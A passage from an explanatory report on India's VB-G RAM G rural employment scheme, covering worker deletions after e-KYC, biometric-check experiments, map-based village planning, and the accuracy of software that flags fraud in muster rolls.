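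Deletions jumped again when e-KYC became compulsory. The Wire reports that a pilot in September 2025 was followed by a registration drive from 1 to 31 October, and that from 1 November the attendance app accepted only workers who had completed the check. Many rural labourers leave in October to find work elsewhere. LibTech India counted about 27 lakh workers deleted and 10.5 lakh added between 10 October and 14 November, according to ThePrint's *27 lakh MGNREGS workers deleted from Oct 10 to Nov 14* (2025).

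About 6 lakh of the net loss were active workers, meaning they had worked at least one day in the previous three years. This is the most worrying figure in the count, because a name that has not appeared on a muster roll for ten years may well belong to someone who has died or left, but 6 lakh recent workers are harder to explain as outdated records. Some could still be fake, since a fake worker who collects wages is also recorded as active.

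The Wire reports LibTech India's observation that states where more workers had completed e-KYC were leading the deletions. Three states appear in its account:

| State | Workers who had completed e-KYC | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 78.4% | 15.92 lakh |
| Tamil Nadu | 67.6% | 0.31 lakh |
| Chhattisgarh | 66.6% | 1.04 lakh |

These figures are weak evidence that e-KYC caused the deletions. Tamil Nadu and Chhattisgarh had almost the same completion rate, but Chhattisgarh deleted more than three times as many workers. Andhra Pradesh accounts for nearly three-fifths of the national total, so something particular to that state must explain much of the total. Deletions could also have raised the completion rates. If 60 of a state's 100 workers have completed e-KYC and the state deletes 20 of the others, its completion rate rises from 60% to 75% without any new checks.

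Ministry officials denied any correlation between the e-KYC drive and the deletions. According to Sanskriti IAS's summary, the ministry says deletions follow a standard procedure from January 2025 that lets workers appeal before they lose their registration. The ministry also promised to protect every genuine worker, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *e-KYC Drive Triggers Mass Deletions in MGNREGA Worker Records*.

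In Andhra Pradesh, LibTech India found no evidence that anyone had followed the procedure, and reported that officials had bypassed the village councils that were supposed to verify deletions. This challenges the ministry more seriously than the correlation does, because whatever prompted the deletions, the procedure cannot protect workers if officials skip it. LibTech India asked the state to display lists of deleted workers at village council offices, restore people it had wrongly removed, and seek an end to mandatory e-KYC and app attendance.

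A public list of the deleted names is the cheaper remedy and probably the better way to test who is right about the deletions. Neighbours know who has died and who is only in Hyderabad for the winter. If villagers read the list and few people come forward to object, most of the deletions were probably justified.

Outsiders could count these deletions because MGNREGA's database made worker-level records public. In its statement on the new Act, LibTech India warned that the Act leaves unclear how detailed the public data will be and how India's data protection law will affect it. If the ministry publishes only state totals, nobody outside government will be able to tell whether a deleted worker had been active.

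### Two experiments with biometric checks

Researchers have tested biometric checks in Indian welfare at a scale rare in social science, with nearly opposite results in two states. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh. The latter two economists had earlier measured theft in Odisha. The cards replaced a system that mostly paid wages through post offices. Workers gave their fingerprints when they enrolled. On payday, an agent in the village used a device to check each worker's fingerprint against the stored prints before handing over the cash.

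The state let the researchers randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received the system. They assigned 112 to receive it early and 45 to wait, then compared the two groups after about two years. By then, only around half of the payments in the early group used the new system. The comparison covers everyone in those areas, with or without a card, so it measures the effect of the system as the state delivered it rather than the effect a perfect system might have had.

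Leakage in the jobs scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% in the comparison areas. Households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending hardly changed, so the money that officials stopped taking went to workers. Collecting a payment took about a fifth less time, and wages arrived sooner. The share of households that got work in the scheme also rose, which is good evidence that the checks were not shutting people out. Over 90% of the workers who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

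Most of the improvement came from a drop in payments that officials reported but real households had not received. Requiring a fingerprint makes this fraud harder because the household has to take part. The share of invented households was similar in both groups.

In the second experiment, reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the same three economists studied ration shops in Jharkhand, where licensed dealers sell subsidised grain to poor households. The state began requiring a household member to prove their identity with a fingerprint matched against Aadhaar. The researchers randomly chose 87 of 132 subdistricts to adopt the requirement early. The ration programme served about 15 million people in the study area.

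The new check by itself did not reduce leakage, and it slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations. About 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began. They were affected most, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%. These households were entitled to the grain and tended to be poorer than the rest.

In 2017 Jharkhand also began using the electronic records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records showed that a dealer had given out less than he had received, the state assumed he still had the difference in stock and sent him less the next month. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. Some dealers had already sold the missing grain, so their customers went short when the smaller delivery arrived. Because the state introduced this change everywhere,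 the evidence that it caused these falls rests on their timing and is weaker than the evidence from the randomised comparison.

### Why the results differ

The two programmes suffered from different kinds of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials could collect wages in the name of someone who never came to the post office, and a fingerprint check makes that harder. A ration dealer can steal from a customer who is present. If she gives her fingerprint for 25 kilograms and he hands over 22, the machine still records a genuine customer and a full ration.

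Andhra Pradesh also kept paying people who had no card or whose check failed. This left room for fraud, but leakage still fell by two-fifths. Jharkhand made the check a condition of getting food, so a household without a linked number had far fewer alternatives. The Smartcards also brought payment closer to home, while the ration machine added a step to a trip people already had to make.

VB-G RAM G's face authentication targets attendance falsely recorded in another person's name, which resembles the fraud that Smartcards reduced. But wages are already paid into bank accounts through Aadhaar, so some of the gains that Andhra Pradesh made in 2012 may no longer be available. The requirement that workers complete e-KYC before they can appear in the attendance app is closer to Jharkhand's rule, although the October exemptions partly relax it.

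The attendance app checks workers at a worse time for them than the checks in either experiment. A labourer in Andhra Pradesh whose fingerprint failed on payday had already done the work and could return the next day to claim the money. A Jharkhand household could at least try the ration shop again later in the month. A worker whose face the app rejects in the morning has to decide whether to dig all day without knowing if she will be paid.

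## Choosing village works with maps and software

All of these checks happen at work sites. The village council still makes the first choice of what to build there, but it now has to use digital maps and stay within limits that the central government sets.

The Act's preamble includes "use of Artificial Intelligence for planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation" among the law's purposes, and Schedule I repeats this as an objective of the scheme. But section 24, which lists the technology for making the scheme transparent, requires councils to plan with satellite images and digital maps. It doesn't mention AI, though the ministry can add other systems by rule.

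### How a work gets into the plan

Every work must come from the council's Viksit Gram Panchayat Plan and fit one of four themes, which are broad enough to cover ponds, roads, cattle shelters and cyclone shelters.

The Act calls its lists of works illustrative. But according to *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026), the planning framework that the central government released just before the scheme began lists 107 approved works, including 32 for repair and maintenance. If officials treat that list as complete, a village that wants something else will have to wait for the central government to add it.

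The Act also sorts councils into categories A, B and C based on measures of development, including how close they are to a town. States must consider the category when they divide money among councils, but the Act does not specify which category should get more. Madhya Pradesh has a different grading plan. Its panchayat minister, Prahlad Singh Patel, said the state would grade councils on performance and tie future funding to the result, according to The Hitavada's *Viksit Bharat G-Ram Ji ensure better planning, effective implementation* (2026). That would reward well-run councils, but their villages may not be the ones that most need works such as ponds.

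Officials then combine the village plans level by level:

| Level | Who prepares or combines the plan | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Gram Panchayat | Gram Sabha |
| Block | Programme Officer, a state official | Block panchayat |
| District | District Programme Coordinator, normally the head of the district administration | District panchayat |
| State | The Act does not specify | Steering committee under the chief secretary or another senior official |

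The Act does not make clear whether the state committee can strike out a pond that a Gram Sabha has approved or must send it back to the village. The central government can also change the requirement for Gram Sabha approval by notification, because it is in Schedule I. Section 19, which only Parliament can amend, is weaker, requiring the council to prepare its plan "after considering the recommendations" of the Gram Sabha.

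A work in the plan still needs an approved design and cost estimate, and then a formal sanction, which officials must give within 30 days. Households should get work within 15 days of applying, so a council that seeks sanction only when people apply could miss that deadline even if every official is on time. Councils therefore need a stock of sanctioned works ready, preferably ones that employ many people.

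### What the planning software does

Councils have to prepare their plans with a geographic information system (GIS), software that lays several maps of the same place over one another. Nair names four platforms for this:

| Platform | What it offers a village planner |
|---|---|
| Yuktdhara | A portal for planning rural works on a map, in use under MGNREGA since 2021 |
| Bhuvan | Satellite images and terrain maps from India's space agency |
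| India-WRIS | Data on rivers, rainfall and groundwater |
| PM Gati Shakti | Maps of existing and planned infrastructure |

The council also draws up a water budget, which compares the water a village receives and can store with the amount its people, animals and crops use.

The maps need to show what the village already has. By 24 September 2026, officials had recorded the locations of 30,149,345 of the 32,391,318 assets created nationwide, or 93%, according to The Hitavada's *CG performs well underVB G RAM G geo-tagging* (2026). About 2.2 million assets, or roughly nine for each village council, had no recorded location. A location tag also doesn't show whether a pond still holds water.

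The Act requires existing assets and proposed works to go into a national register, the Viksit Bharat National Rural Infrastructure Stack, whether the jobs scheme or another central, state or local programme pays for them. If the irrigation department has already proposed a check dam on a stream, the council should be able to see it before planning another one there.

All this gives a council a map of existing assets, gaps and possible sites for new works. Designs, cost estimates and notes on expected results must also go through the scheme's digital systems, which can generate them or accept uploads.

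Most of this is ordinary mapping. A planner might ask for land with a gentle slope and soil that holds water, at least 500 metres from the nearest pond. The software checks each condition, and a villager who disagrees with the result can ask which condition a site failed. AI could help earlier by recognising ponds in satellite images, or later by predicting which ponds will fill with silt. The ministry has not named a tool that uses AI to rank proposed works. BhuPRAHARI uses AI, but it tracks existing assets.

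A second planning system complicates this. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which is responsible for village councils, has its own Gram Panchayat Development Plan. The ministry's *Preparation of Panchayat Development Plan 2026-27* (2026) gives guidance on village, block and district plans. IANS's *Viksit Bharat can be realised only through Viksit Panchayats* (2026) shows that the ministry's planning campaign was still going in October.

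That ministry also has its own mapping tool, Gram Manchitra. According to NIC's *Gram Manchitra Transforming Rural India with Geo-Spatial Technology*, it uses 1:10,000-scale maps and a database of 3.5 million assets such as schools, banks and post offices. The ministry has launched a new version of its Panchayat Advancement Index, which assesses councils against nine development goals to help them find gaps, according to IANS's *Govt to make Gram Panchayats an effective hub of rural governance* (2026).

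The jobs Act calls for a single plan that many schemes fund. Unless the two ministries merge their plans or keep them closely linked, a council may have to plan the same village twice, and a pond could appear in one plan but not the other.

### A pond or a road

Suppose a village expects ₹20 lakh for new works next year. It could dig a pond for ₹10 lakh or build a road to an outlying hamlet for ₹12 lakh, but it can't afford both.

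The pond would be 50 metres long, 40 metres wide and 3 metres deep, and hold 6,000 cubic metres. The software calculates that 20 hectares drain towards the site. If 800 millimetres of rain falls a year and a fifth of it runs off, about 32,000 cubic metres of water will reach the pond, enough to fill it five times. At another site, only 2 hectares drain towards a pond of the same size, and the same rain would fill little more than half of it. The software can reasonably rank the first site higher. For the road, it could measure the route, count the stream crossings and estimate how many houses are far from an all-weather road.

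It could also compare how much employment each project would create. If one person digs two cubic metres a day, the pond needs 3,000 person-days of work, or ₹9 lakh in wages at ₹300 a day. That is enough to give 60 households 50 days each. If materials take 60% of the road's budget, the remaining ₹4.8 lakh pays for only 1,600 person-days. The scheme limits materials to 40% of costs but applies the limit across the whole district, so the road could go ahead if other works there spent a smaller share on materials.

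These figures don't show whether the village needs a pond more than a road. To rank the two, somebody has to decide how much stored water is worth compared with an easier trip to the hospital. Nair reports that the framework partly settles this in advance by setting a spending share of at least 65% for areas where groundwater is over-exploited or critical, around 40% for semi-critical areas and 30% for safe ones. These add up to more than 100%, so each is presumably the share of an area's own money that must go to water works.

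If officials applied the rule to this village alone and rated its groundwater critical, the village would have to spend ₹13 lakh on water, leaving ₹7 lakh, too little for the road. With a semi-critical rating, it would have ₹12 lakh left and could just afford the road. But the shares probably apply to a whole block, so the village might still get its road if its neighbours dug enough ponds.

The software also lacks information about who would benefit. The fields below the pond might all belong to one family, or the hamlet might be cut off every monsoon, which a map made from dry-season images would not show. A government manual from July 2026, *Training Manual for Water Sufficient Panchayats*, has villagers draw maps of their households and resources and walk the land together. Meetings can miss people too. The manual tells trainers to ask which groups suffer most from water shortages, who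 did not attend the planning meetings and who stayed silent. It also notes that women do much of the work of managing water but that planners still hear too little from them.

If the Gram Sabha chooses the road, the council puts it in the plan, and officials check that it fits a permitted theme before they sanction it. The software does not approve or reject anything, which is consistent with the assurance Hindustan Times reported in July. Its ranking could still influence the result, because officials who sanction a low-ranked road may later have to justify it to an auditor, which is unlikely if they follow the ranking.

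### Local choice and national priorities

The government wants to move away from what the Press Information Bureau called "fragmented provisioning" in a December 2025 paper. In a May 2026 paper, the Bureau describes the new planning as bottom-up, with villages setting priorities in their Gram Sabhas, and says it will close gaps instead of supporting "scattered or one-off works". The framework calls the old method "wish list" planning.

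Water is a good reason to plan across several villages. The *Training Manual for Water Sufficient Panchayats* explains that soil from unprotected upper fields can wash down and silt up the land below, and that a chain of ponds holds rainwater long enough for more of it to soak into the ground. A village that plans alone might dig its pond in the right place and still have it fill with soil from a neighbour's hillside. A block official with both villages' plans on one map could get the hillside treated before the pond is dug.

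The register could also stop two departments from paying for the same work by mistake, if both enter their projects accurately. The fraud checks would have to catch deliberate double billing.

Critics of the Act say national templates and fixed budgets narrow the village's choice. The complaint about templates is partly an old one, because MGNREGA also had a schedule of permitted works and a limit on materials. But the new Act also uses the national register to standardise designs. Standard designs make costs easier to compare, but they may not suit the soil or slopes in some villages.

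The fixed budget is a bigger change. Under MGNREGA, central money for wages was supposed to rise with demand for work. If enough people applied, the village in the example could in principle have dug the pond and built the road. Now that central money is capped, the two projects compete for it, and whoever sets the rules for ranking them has more power. Even if a council prepares its plan from the bottom up, the spending shares may already have ruled out what most people asked for.

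Village planning was uneven before the new Act. A Ministry of Panchayati Raj committee under S. M. Vijayanand, a former secretary, examined the development plans that village councils prepare. According to the foreword to its report, *Enhancing The Quality of Gram Panchayat Development Plan*, the plans still vary in quality, inclusiveness and effectiveness. In a village where a few powerful families dominate the meeting, a map showing which hamlets have no road could strengthen the case of people the council usually ignores.

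There is little evidence yet that mapped planning produces better assets. The most relevant pilot was outside the scheme. The government think tank NITI Aayog helped develop Jalagam, a web application for water budgeting, and tried it in 18 blocks. NITI Aayog's *Water Budgeting* (2025) says the pilot showed that structured water management improves water security. A good monsoon also improves water security, so the result is convincing only if similar blocks without the application did worse.

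The ministry could run a more direct test on existing works. Yuktdhara has been in use for five years, long enough for ponds planned with it to have gone through several dry seasons. In May, inspectors could measure how much water is left in a random sample of these ponds and in ponds of the same age and size that councils in similar areas planned without Yuktdhara.

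## How software flags suspicious records

Once work starts on a project, it produces attendance, measurement and payment records that software can search for signs of fraud. For VB-G RAM G, the ministry has confirmed only methods that work on photographs. The attendance app matches each worker's face and checks that a live person is present, and separate software compares photographs and flags any that look reused, as Jagran reported in October 2026.

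Other official descriptions are vaguer. Lokmat Times (2025), reporting a ministry official's account of the Bill, called it "armed with AI-based fraud detection", a phrase that doesn't explain how the detection works. In July 2026, Hindustan Times mentioned only "potential irregularities" and trends. The same month, the National Informatics Centre reported that the ministry planned to add pattern recognition, predictive analytics and automated risk assessment to its audit portal, so the portal, which Chouhan had launched in June as AI-enabled, apparently still lacked the features that would do most of the detecting.

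Banks, insurers and audit offices also use fixed rules, outlier scores, trained models and satellite images, which are the standard ways to flag suspicious records. The ministry may already use some of them on muster rolls, but it hasn't said so.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that an official sets and software checks against every record. On a muster roll, it might flag a worker who appears at two sites on one day, a household that has passed 125 days of work, or attendance dated in the weeks when the state had stopped all works for the harvest. The national auditor used such a rule to search for workers over 90 in Himachal Pradesh.

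Some rules flag impossible records. Nobody can dig at two sites 40 kilometres apart on the same morning, so at least one of those entries is wrong, though a clerk may just have typed the wrong job card number. Other rules, like the one about age, flag records that are only unlikely, so they will flag more honest people.

Rules can flag large sums in suspicious payments without AI. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony for the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Small Business Administration checked its early pandemic loans with a rules-based tool that used no AI. The tool identified $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible borrowers or that borrowers used for unauthorised purposes. This is a good reason to try rules on muster rolls before anything more elaborate.

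But officials who know a rule can avoid it. If the software flags households with more than 125 days, a dishonest official can stop at 124 and put the remaining fake days on another household's card.

### Duplicate names, accounts and photographs

Duplicate matching looks for the same person, account or picture in records where they should be different. Exact matching misses too many duplicate names because clerks spell the same name differently. Software can instead count the letters it has to add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. "Lakshmi" and "Laxmi", two spellings of the same name, are three changes apart, while "Ramesh" and "Rakesh", two different names, are only one change apart. A limit loose enough to match the first pair will also match the second, unless the software compares other details such as age, village and father's name.

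Dates matter when software matches muster rolls with death records. In a US example that Thomas cites, auditors compared people receiving a health insurance tax credit with a list of deaths and found more than 58,000 matches. In 7,000 of them, the person had died before enrolling, which is much harder to explain innocently than a death after enrolling. In the jobs scheme, a worker who died on 20 June could still be owed wages for the first half of the month, so the software should compare the date of death with the day of work rather than the day of payment.

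Bank account numbers give a clearer match because they are either the same or different. Two workers on a muster roll who share an account may be married, but nine workers sharing one is a reason to investigate.

Software can find repeated photographs by computing a short code from each file and looking for matches. This is fast but catches only exact copies, since cropping a picture changes its code. To catch altered copies, the software has to compare what the pictures look like. It must also distinguish a reused picture from a new picture of the same worker. If a worker is photographed on both Tuesday and Wednesday, her face should match, but the folds in her sari and the shadow on the wall behind her should not be identical.

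The Ministry of Rural Development already uses something similar in its rural housing scheme, Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana–Gramin (PMAY-G), which gives poor families money to build a house. Its *Introduction of AwaasPlus App under PMAY-G* (2025), a reply to the lower house of parliament, describes software that calculates a similarity score between the house under inspection and others nearby. A high score could mean that somebody has photographed one house for two families, or that neighbours built to the same design after choosing from the set of house types in the scheme's app.

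Searching for one person registered under two names is harder, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of faces. Among n faces there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 workers, that gives:

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons

If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people, it will produce about five false matches among 1,000 honest workers. A group of 100,000 workers has about 5 billion pairs, so the same error rate produces about 50,000 false matches. The daily attendance check avoids this problem because it compares each worker only with her own stored picture, so 1,000 workers need 1,000 comparisons.

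An operator can reduce false matches by comparing only people in neighbouring villages or by requiring a closer match, but either change will let some real duplicates through. Sisters may also cause far more than their share of these false matches, because they look alike and often live in the same village.

### Outlier scores

An outlier score measures how far a record lies from others of its kind. A common version uses the median, the middle value when the records are in order, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that middle value:

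score = (value − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The factor 1.4826 puts the score on roughly the same scale as the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Analysts often flag scores above 3.5 or below −3.5, but they can choose a different cut-off.

Suppose a block has seven new ponds. For each, the software divides the person-days on the muster rolls by the volume of earth recorded in the measurement book. The results, in person-days per 100 cubic metres, are 46, 48, 50, 51, 53, 55 and 90. Their median is 51. Their distances from it are 5, 3, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 39, and the median distance is 3. The software flags the last pond, which scores 39 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 8.8, but not the first, which scores −1.1.

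An ordinary score based on the average and standard deviation would have missed the last pond. The pond's extreme value raises both, so it scores only about 2.2. The median hardly moves when one record is extreme, so it is the better choice when the data may contain fraud.

The flagged pond's record might still be accurate. Rocky ground takes longer to dig, so the software should compare ponds in similar soil. It can also miss padded records. If officials have padded most of the rolls in a block to 75 person-days per 100 cubic metres, 75 becomes normal and an accurate record of 50 looks unusual.

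The formula can also fail on ordinary muster rolls. If more than half the workers attended all six days of a week, the median is six and the median absolute deviation is zero. The formula then divides by zero, so the software's designers need another way to handle those rolls.

The housing scheme's dashboard breaks down data by age, category and speed of construction to find "anomalies, outliers, discrepancies", according to the Ministry of Rural Development's *Transparency under Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana* (2025). The reply does not give a formula, but it shows that the ministry has experience with this kind of search, which would be fairly easy to transfer to muster rolls.

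### Models trained on past audits

Engineers can also train a model to find warning signs itself. They give it old muster rolls with the audit result for each one, and it learns which features were more common on the fraudulent rolls. It then scores each new roll, often with an estimated probability of fraud.

Suppose 2% of audited rolls were fraudulent, so the odds of fraud were 1 to 49. Suppose also that full attendance every day was three times as common on fraudulent rolls as on honest ones, and shared bank accounts were five times as common. For a roll with both signs, a simple model multiplies the odds by three and then by five, giving 15 to 49, or a probability of about 23%. That is more than ten times the average, but the roll is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

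The multiplication is correct only if the two signs occur independently among honest rolls and also among fraudulent ones. A family that works together and shares an account can easily produce both signs, so the model counts one innocent fact twice. More complex models can learn to recognise such combinations, but they need more audited examples, and an official will find their scores harder to explain to the family.

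Indian banks already use a scoring model for a related problem. According to TaxGuru, 29 banks have adopted MuleHunter.AI, which the Reserve Bank's innovation arm built to find the "mule" accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. It scores accounts using transaction data and customer profiles. An account that collects ten villagers' wages and is empty by evening might look similar to a mule account. The jobs ministry can't see that pattern in a muster roll, so it would need the banks' help and rules on what they may share.

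### Images of the works

Image-analysis software can count the people in a site photograph and compare the total with the muster roll. It can also compare satellite images from before and after the work to check whether the work was done. If the rolls record 3,000 person-days on a pond and the field looks the same in both images, an inspector should visit.

Resolution limits what a satellite image can show. If each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, a pond 50 metres long and 40 metres wide fills about 20 pixels, which is enough to see. A drainage channel two metres wide is much narrower than one pixel, so sharper images or a drone would help. But a single image from above will not show whether a pond full of water is three metres deep or only one and a half, which makes it easy to bill for twice the digging actually done.

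Photographs from the ground show more detail. The housing software identifies permanent and temporary walls and roofs, doors, windows and people in pictures of a finished house, then recommends one picture for approval. A similar model for the jobs scheme could check photographs for an excavator at the edge of a pond, but it would miss any excavator that left before the supervisor took the picture.

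### How many flags are right

When fraud is rare, even accurate software can flag more honest records than fraudulent ones. Suppose it checks 1,000,000 attendance entries, of which 2% are false. If it catches 80% of the false entries and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 16,000 false entries and 49,000 honest ones.

| | Entries | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
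| Honest entries | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 935,000 |

Precision is 16,000 / 65,000, or about 25%. About three out of four flags fall on honest entries, because these outnumber false ones by 49 to 1 and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags.

At ₹300 a day, the software would stop ₹48 lakh of fraudulent wages and delay ₹1.47 crore of honest wages. An official who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,350 eight-hour days to check them all. At the same rates, the 2.28 billion person-days recorded in 2025–26 would have produced about 148 million flags. But fraud often clusters, as it did in Jaisalmer, so one visit to an empty site can settle thousands of flags.

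The same software does much better where fraud is common:

| Share of entries that are false | True flags per million entries | False flags per million entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 20% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

Supporters and critics of the plan may therefore disagree about the software mainly because they disagree about the amount of fraud. The household surveys failed to confirm between a fifth and three-fifths of official workdays, depending on the year. Most flags could be correct if most of those days were fake attendance, but most could be wrong if the surveys missed a lot of real work. The share of flags that are correct would also fall if the software deterred fraud. In a district that cut false entries from 10% to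 2%, that share would drop from 64% to 25%, and an official who looked only at that figure might think the software had stopped working.

Catching more fraud would improve precision only slightly. If the software caught all 20,000 false entries in the first example but still flagged 5% of honest ones, precision would rise to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 77%.

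A second check is one way to do that. Suppose a different test, with the same error rates, examines the 65,000 flagged entries. It keeps 12,800 of the true flags and 2,450 of the false ones, for a precision of 84%, but the two tests together catch only 64% of the fraud. The calculation also assumes that their errors are unrelated, whereas two tests that rely on the same dark photograph will often be wrong about the same person.

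The Small Business Administration did something like this with its pandemic loans. After automated screening flagged loans, a machine-learning tool rated applications for fraud risk and helped clear batches of flagged loans that looked low-risk. Clearing low-risk entries may be the best use of a model in the jobs scheme too, at least at first. Workers whose entries it clears correctly get paid sooner. If it clears a fraudulent entry by mistake, the government loses a day's wage that it would have lost without the software.

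Thomas warns that false positives can delay or prevent payments to people entitled to them. He adds that if there are too many errors, an agency may spend more time finding them than the software saves.

### Where detection goes wrong

The software in the invented example has fixed error rates. Real error rates vary from place to place and are often highest where the records are worst.

A trained model's scores depend on where auditors have looked. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 muster rolls, 50 of them fraudulent. Auditors check every roll in the first district and find all 50. In the second they check 100 and find 5. If engineers label every unaudited roll as honest, the first district appears to have a fraud rate of 5% and the second a rate of 0.5%. A model trained on these labels will rate rolls from the first district as ten times as suspicious. If auditors use those ratings to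 decide where to go, they will visit the first district even more often and find more fraud there, which will seem to confirm the ratings.

This would be a serious problem in India, where some states audit nearly all their village councils and others audit fewer than a quarter. Engineers can avoid the simplest version of the problem by training only on audited rolls, which gives 5% in both districts. That works only if the auditors chose their 100 rolls at random. If they chose villages near a main road, the training data still includes nothing about the rest. Some audit results are also wrong, since villagers who shared the proceeds may have kept quiet.

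Poor records cause errors in every method. Vajiram & Ravi's *CAG Uses AI Audits to Detect Fraud in State Schemes* notes that states' digital finance systems vary widely in maturity. The same software might therefore produce useful flags in a state with good records and mostly noise in a state with poor ones. In the jobs scheme, some officials have hidden late payments by recording work as done later than it was. About 2.2 million assets had no recorded location in September 2026, so image software would have no location to check for them.

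Poor mobile coverage can also make honest records look suspicious. The October version of the app lets sites without a signal upload attendance later. A rule might reasonably flag attendance that reaches the server many hours after the photograph, since somebody could have altered it in between, but it would also flag every honest entry from a hill village with no coverage.

Remote villages can look unusual for other reasons. In a small hamlet, most people may share a surname, and several may use one relative's bank account because the nearest branch is hours away. Small crews are also more likely to produce extreme figures by chance. If each worker has a 90% chance of turning up on a given day, a crew of five will have full attendance on 59% of days, but a crew of 50 will have it on only about 0.5%. A rule that flags full attendance as suspicious is therefore reasonable for large crews,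 but it would often flag small crews that had done nothing wrong.

Comparing villages with others of similar size and signal coverage would remove some of these errors. It would also be a practical way to meet an aim of India's AI governance frameworks, which World Trade Scanner's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Rural India* describes as meant to prevent "exclusion and administrative harm". To find out whether detection software prevents such harm, officials would have to compare its false-positive rates in remote and well-connected villages.

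Dishonest people also change their methods once they know how the software works. A supervisor who knows that it checks for reused photos can take 30 photos of each worker in one afternoon and use a different one each day. The liveness test in the new app should make that harder, if the supervisor uses the real app.

In October 2026 the Congress party, which is in opposition in Uttar Pradesh, alleged that attendance records and photographs had been forged in nine of the state's districts, according to Hindustan Times' *UP Congress chief slams BJP over VB G RAM G ‘attendance fraud’* (2026). On 4 November the party's general secretary Jairam Ramesh, a former rural development minister, said that cases involving copied apps kept coming to light. The New Indian Express' *How many sins in Lord Ram's name?* (2026) says he had shared a media report of people using a copy of the attendance app to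 mark large numbers of workers present from photographs stored on their phones.

Congress has an interest in making the scheme look bad, but officials in one of the districts, Sant Kabir Nagar, had already acted. They moved to end the service of 24 people over irregular attendance on muster rolls, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported on 2 November. A deputy labour commissioner ordered the removal of a supervisor who had uploaded forged attendance. He also warned that if irregularities in the app recurred, he would treat the block's programme officers as involved. The warning gives those officers a reason to watch the app closely, but also a reason not to report any irregularities they find.

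These cases show that the method suspected in Rajasthan in August had spread, or that people elsewhere had thought of it independently. The forged attendance may date from before the October version of the app was launched, so the cases do not show that people have beaten that version. By late November, officials in Rampur, also in Uttar Pradesh, had increased monitoring of 1.13 lakh job card holders although they had found no case there, according to Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका!* (2026).

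Adaptation by fraudsters is a particular problem for trained models, because their training examples don't include kinds of fraud that nobody has detected before. Thomas also warns of "data poisoning", in which someone alters the training data to change how a model behaves. In the jobs scheme, an official could do this without hacking, by persuading auditors to record a fraudulent roll as honest. This would protect him and also make the next model trained on the audit records less likely to flag similar rolls.

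### Results from other Indian schemes

Several Indian programmes already use AI to look for fraud. Figures on how many flags officials checked and how many they upheld would be the most useful, but they are rare.

| System | What the software flagged | What officials upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rural housing, Prayagraj district | 61,566 applications | About 42,000, or 68% |
| Ayushman Bharat health insurance | Over 4.63 lakh claims | No count of claims; ₹133.6 crore of ₹272 crore rejected before payment |
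| Municipal purchases, Madhya Pradesh | No count | 392 officials and staff held responsible |
| Comptroller and Auditor General | No count | "Numerous" cases |

The clearest figures come from Prayagraj, in Uttar Pradesh, where housing applicants uploaded photographs of their current homes and software looked for signs of a permanent building, such as concrete walls, which would make an applicant ineligible. PropNewsTime's *AI flags 42,000 ineligible PMAY-G applicants in Prayagraj after self-survey verification* (2026) reports that the software flagged 61,566 of 164,953 applications. Local officials then confirmed through field checks that about 42,000 applicants were ineligible. The headline gives 42,000 as the number AI flagged, which leaves out the roughly 19,600 flagged applicants whom officials did not find ineligible.

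The software was probably less accurate than the one in the invented example, even though its precision was higher (68% compared with 25%). Even if every applicant it passed was eligible, it wrongly flagged about 16% of eligible applicants, more than three times the rate in the example. Its precision was high because at least a quarter of all applicants were ineligible. If software with the same false-positive rate checked attendance entries of which 2% were false, its precision would be at most 11%.

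The Prayagraj figures do not show how many ineligible households the software missed among the 103,387 applications it passed. Officials could estimate this by visiting a random sample of those homes. If they visited 1,000 and found 50 ineligible families, they could estimate that the software had missed about 5,200 and caught 89% of ineligible applicants. Under the housing scheme's guidelines, block officials should already inspect 10% of houses during construction, as far as possible, and district officials should inspect 2%. Those visits could help if officials chose the houses at random and recorded whether each family had been eligible.

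The ministry's two replies to Parliament describe the software but don't report how many of its flags proved correct across the housing scheme. The government later said that AI and machine learning ensure that "every house built is genuine and every beneficiary verified", according to IANS's *3 Crore Rural Homes Built Under PMAY-G, AI Tools Boost Transparency* (2026). The Prayagraj result doesn't support a claim that strong, since officials there had to visit homes to find out which flags were correct.

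Ayushman Bharat, the government's health insurance scheme for poorer families, checks hospital claims with 61 triggers, 14 of which use AI or related techniques such as reading text from scanned documents. Dwivedi (2026) reports in *AI surveillance, flying squads, audits* that these flagged over 4.63 lakh claims between September 2023 and March 2025, and that the National Health Authority passed the flagged claims to state governments. Citing the authority's annual report, Dwivedi puts the value of suspicious claims at ₹272 crore and the value rejected before payment at ₹133.6 crore.

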